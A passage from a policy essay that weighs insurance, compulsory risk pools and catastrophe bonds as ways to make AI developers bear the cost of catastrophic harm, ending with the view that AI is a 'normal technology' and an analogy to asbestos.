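Insurers are not volunteering for the role either. CSIS describes them as regulating AI "by withdrawal", because they exclude it from coverage instead of setting standards for it. Trout's scheme depends on compulsion, so this does not refute it, but it suggests that the government would have to create the pool. Even a writer who works for AIUC, the AI insurance start-up, asked in a post for the Institute for Law & AI whether outside checks would turn into "box-ticking exercises".

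Compulsory insurance also depends on legal liability, because an insurer that expects to pay no claims has no reason to inspect the companies it covers. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, argues that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they do unless they are liable for it.

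The size of insurance policies also limits how much insurers have reason to spend on prevention. Weil said in 2024 that the largest policies reached about $10 billion. An insurer with $10 billion at stake and a 0.05 percent chance of losing it expects to pay $5 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would not make developers much more careful. At $200 billion, the expected claim is $100 million, which would pay for a serious team of inspectors but is far less than the $3 billion precaution. Trout limits his proposal to losses that insurers can bear and expects the government to handle larger ones.

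Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends. Investors would place money in a separate fund, and the developer would pay them regular interest for bearing the risk. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, they would lose some or all of their money, which could help pay for the damage. A careless developer might have to offer higher interest, so it would pay for its carelessness before any accident. But a $10 billion bond would cover only 0.05 percent of a $20 trillion loss, and investors would find the risk as hard to judge as insurers do.

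### If AI is a normal technology

Much of this debate assumes that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify special rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, call AI a "normal technology", a description that Doctorow has adopted. They expect AI to have large effects, but think these will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They would put more effort into making society resilient than into preparing for a sudden loss of control.

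If they are right, courts and insurers will have time to learn from ordinary accidents, as hospitals and manufacturers did after the CT overdoses. The $20 trillion example would then be a poor guide to policy, and rules designed around it could discourage useful products for little benefit. Their view is harder to apply to a model that can find flaws in thousands of programs, because attackers can use it before organisations adapt.

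Gradual adoption also does not guarantee that anyone will notice the harm. Asbestos spread gradually, and British officials waited 18 years after Collis's findings for a proper survey. A similar early survey for AI would need developers to share records of how people use their models and what happens to those people afterwards.
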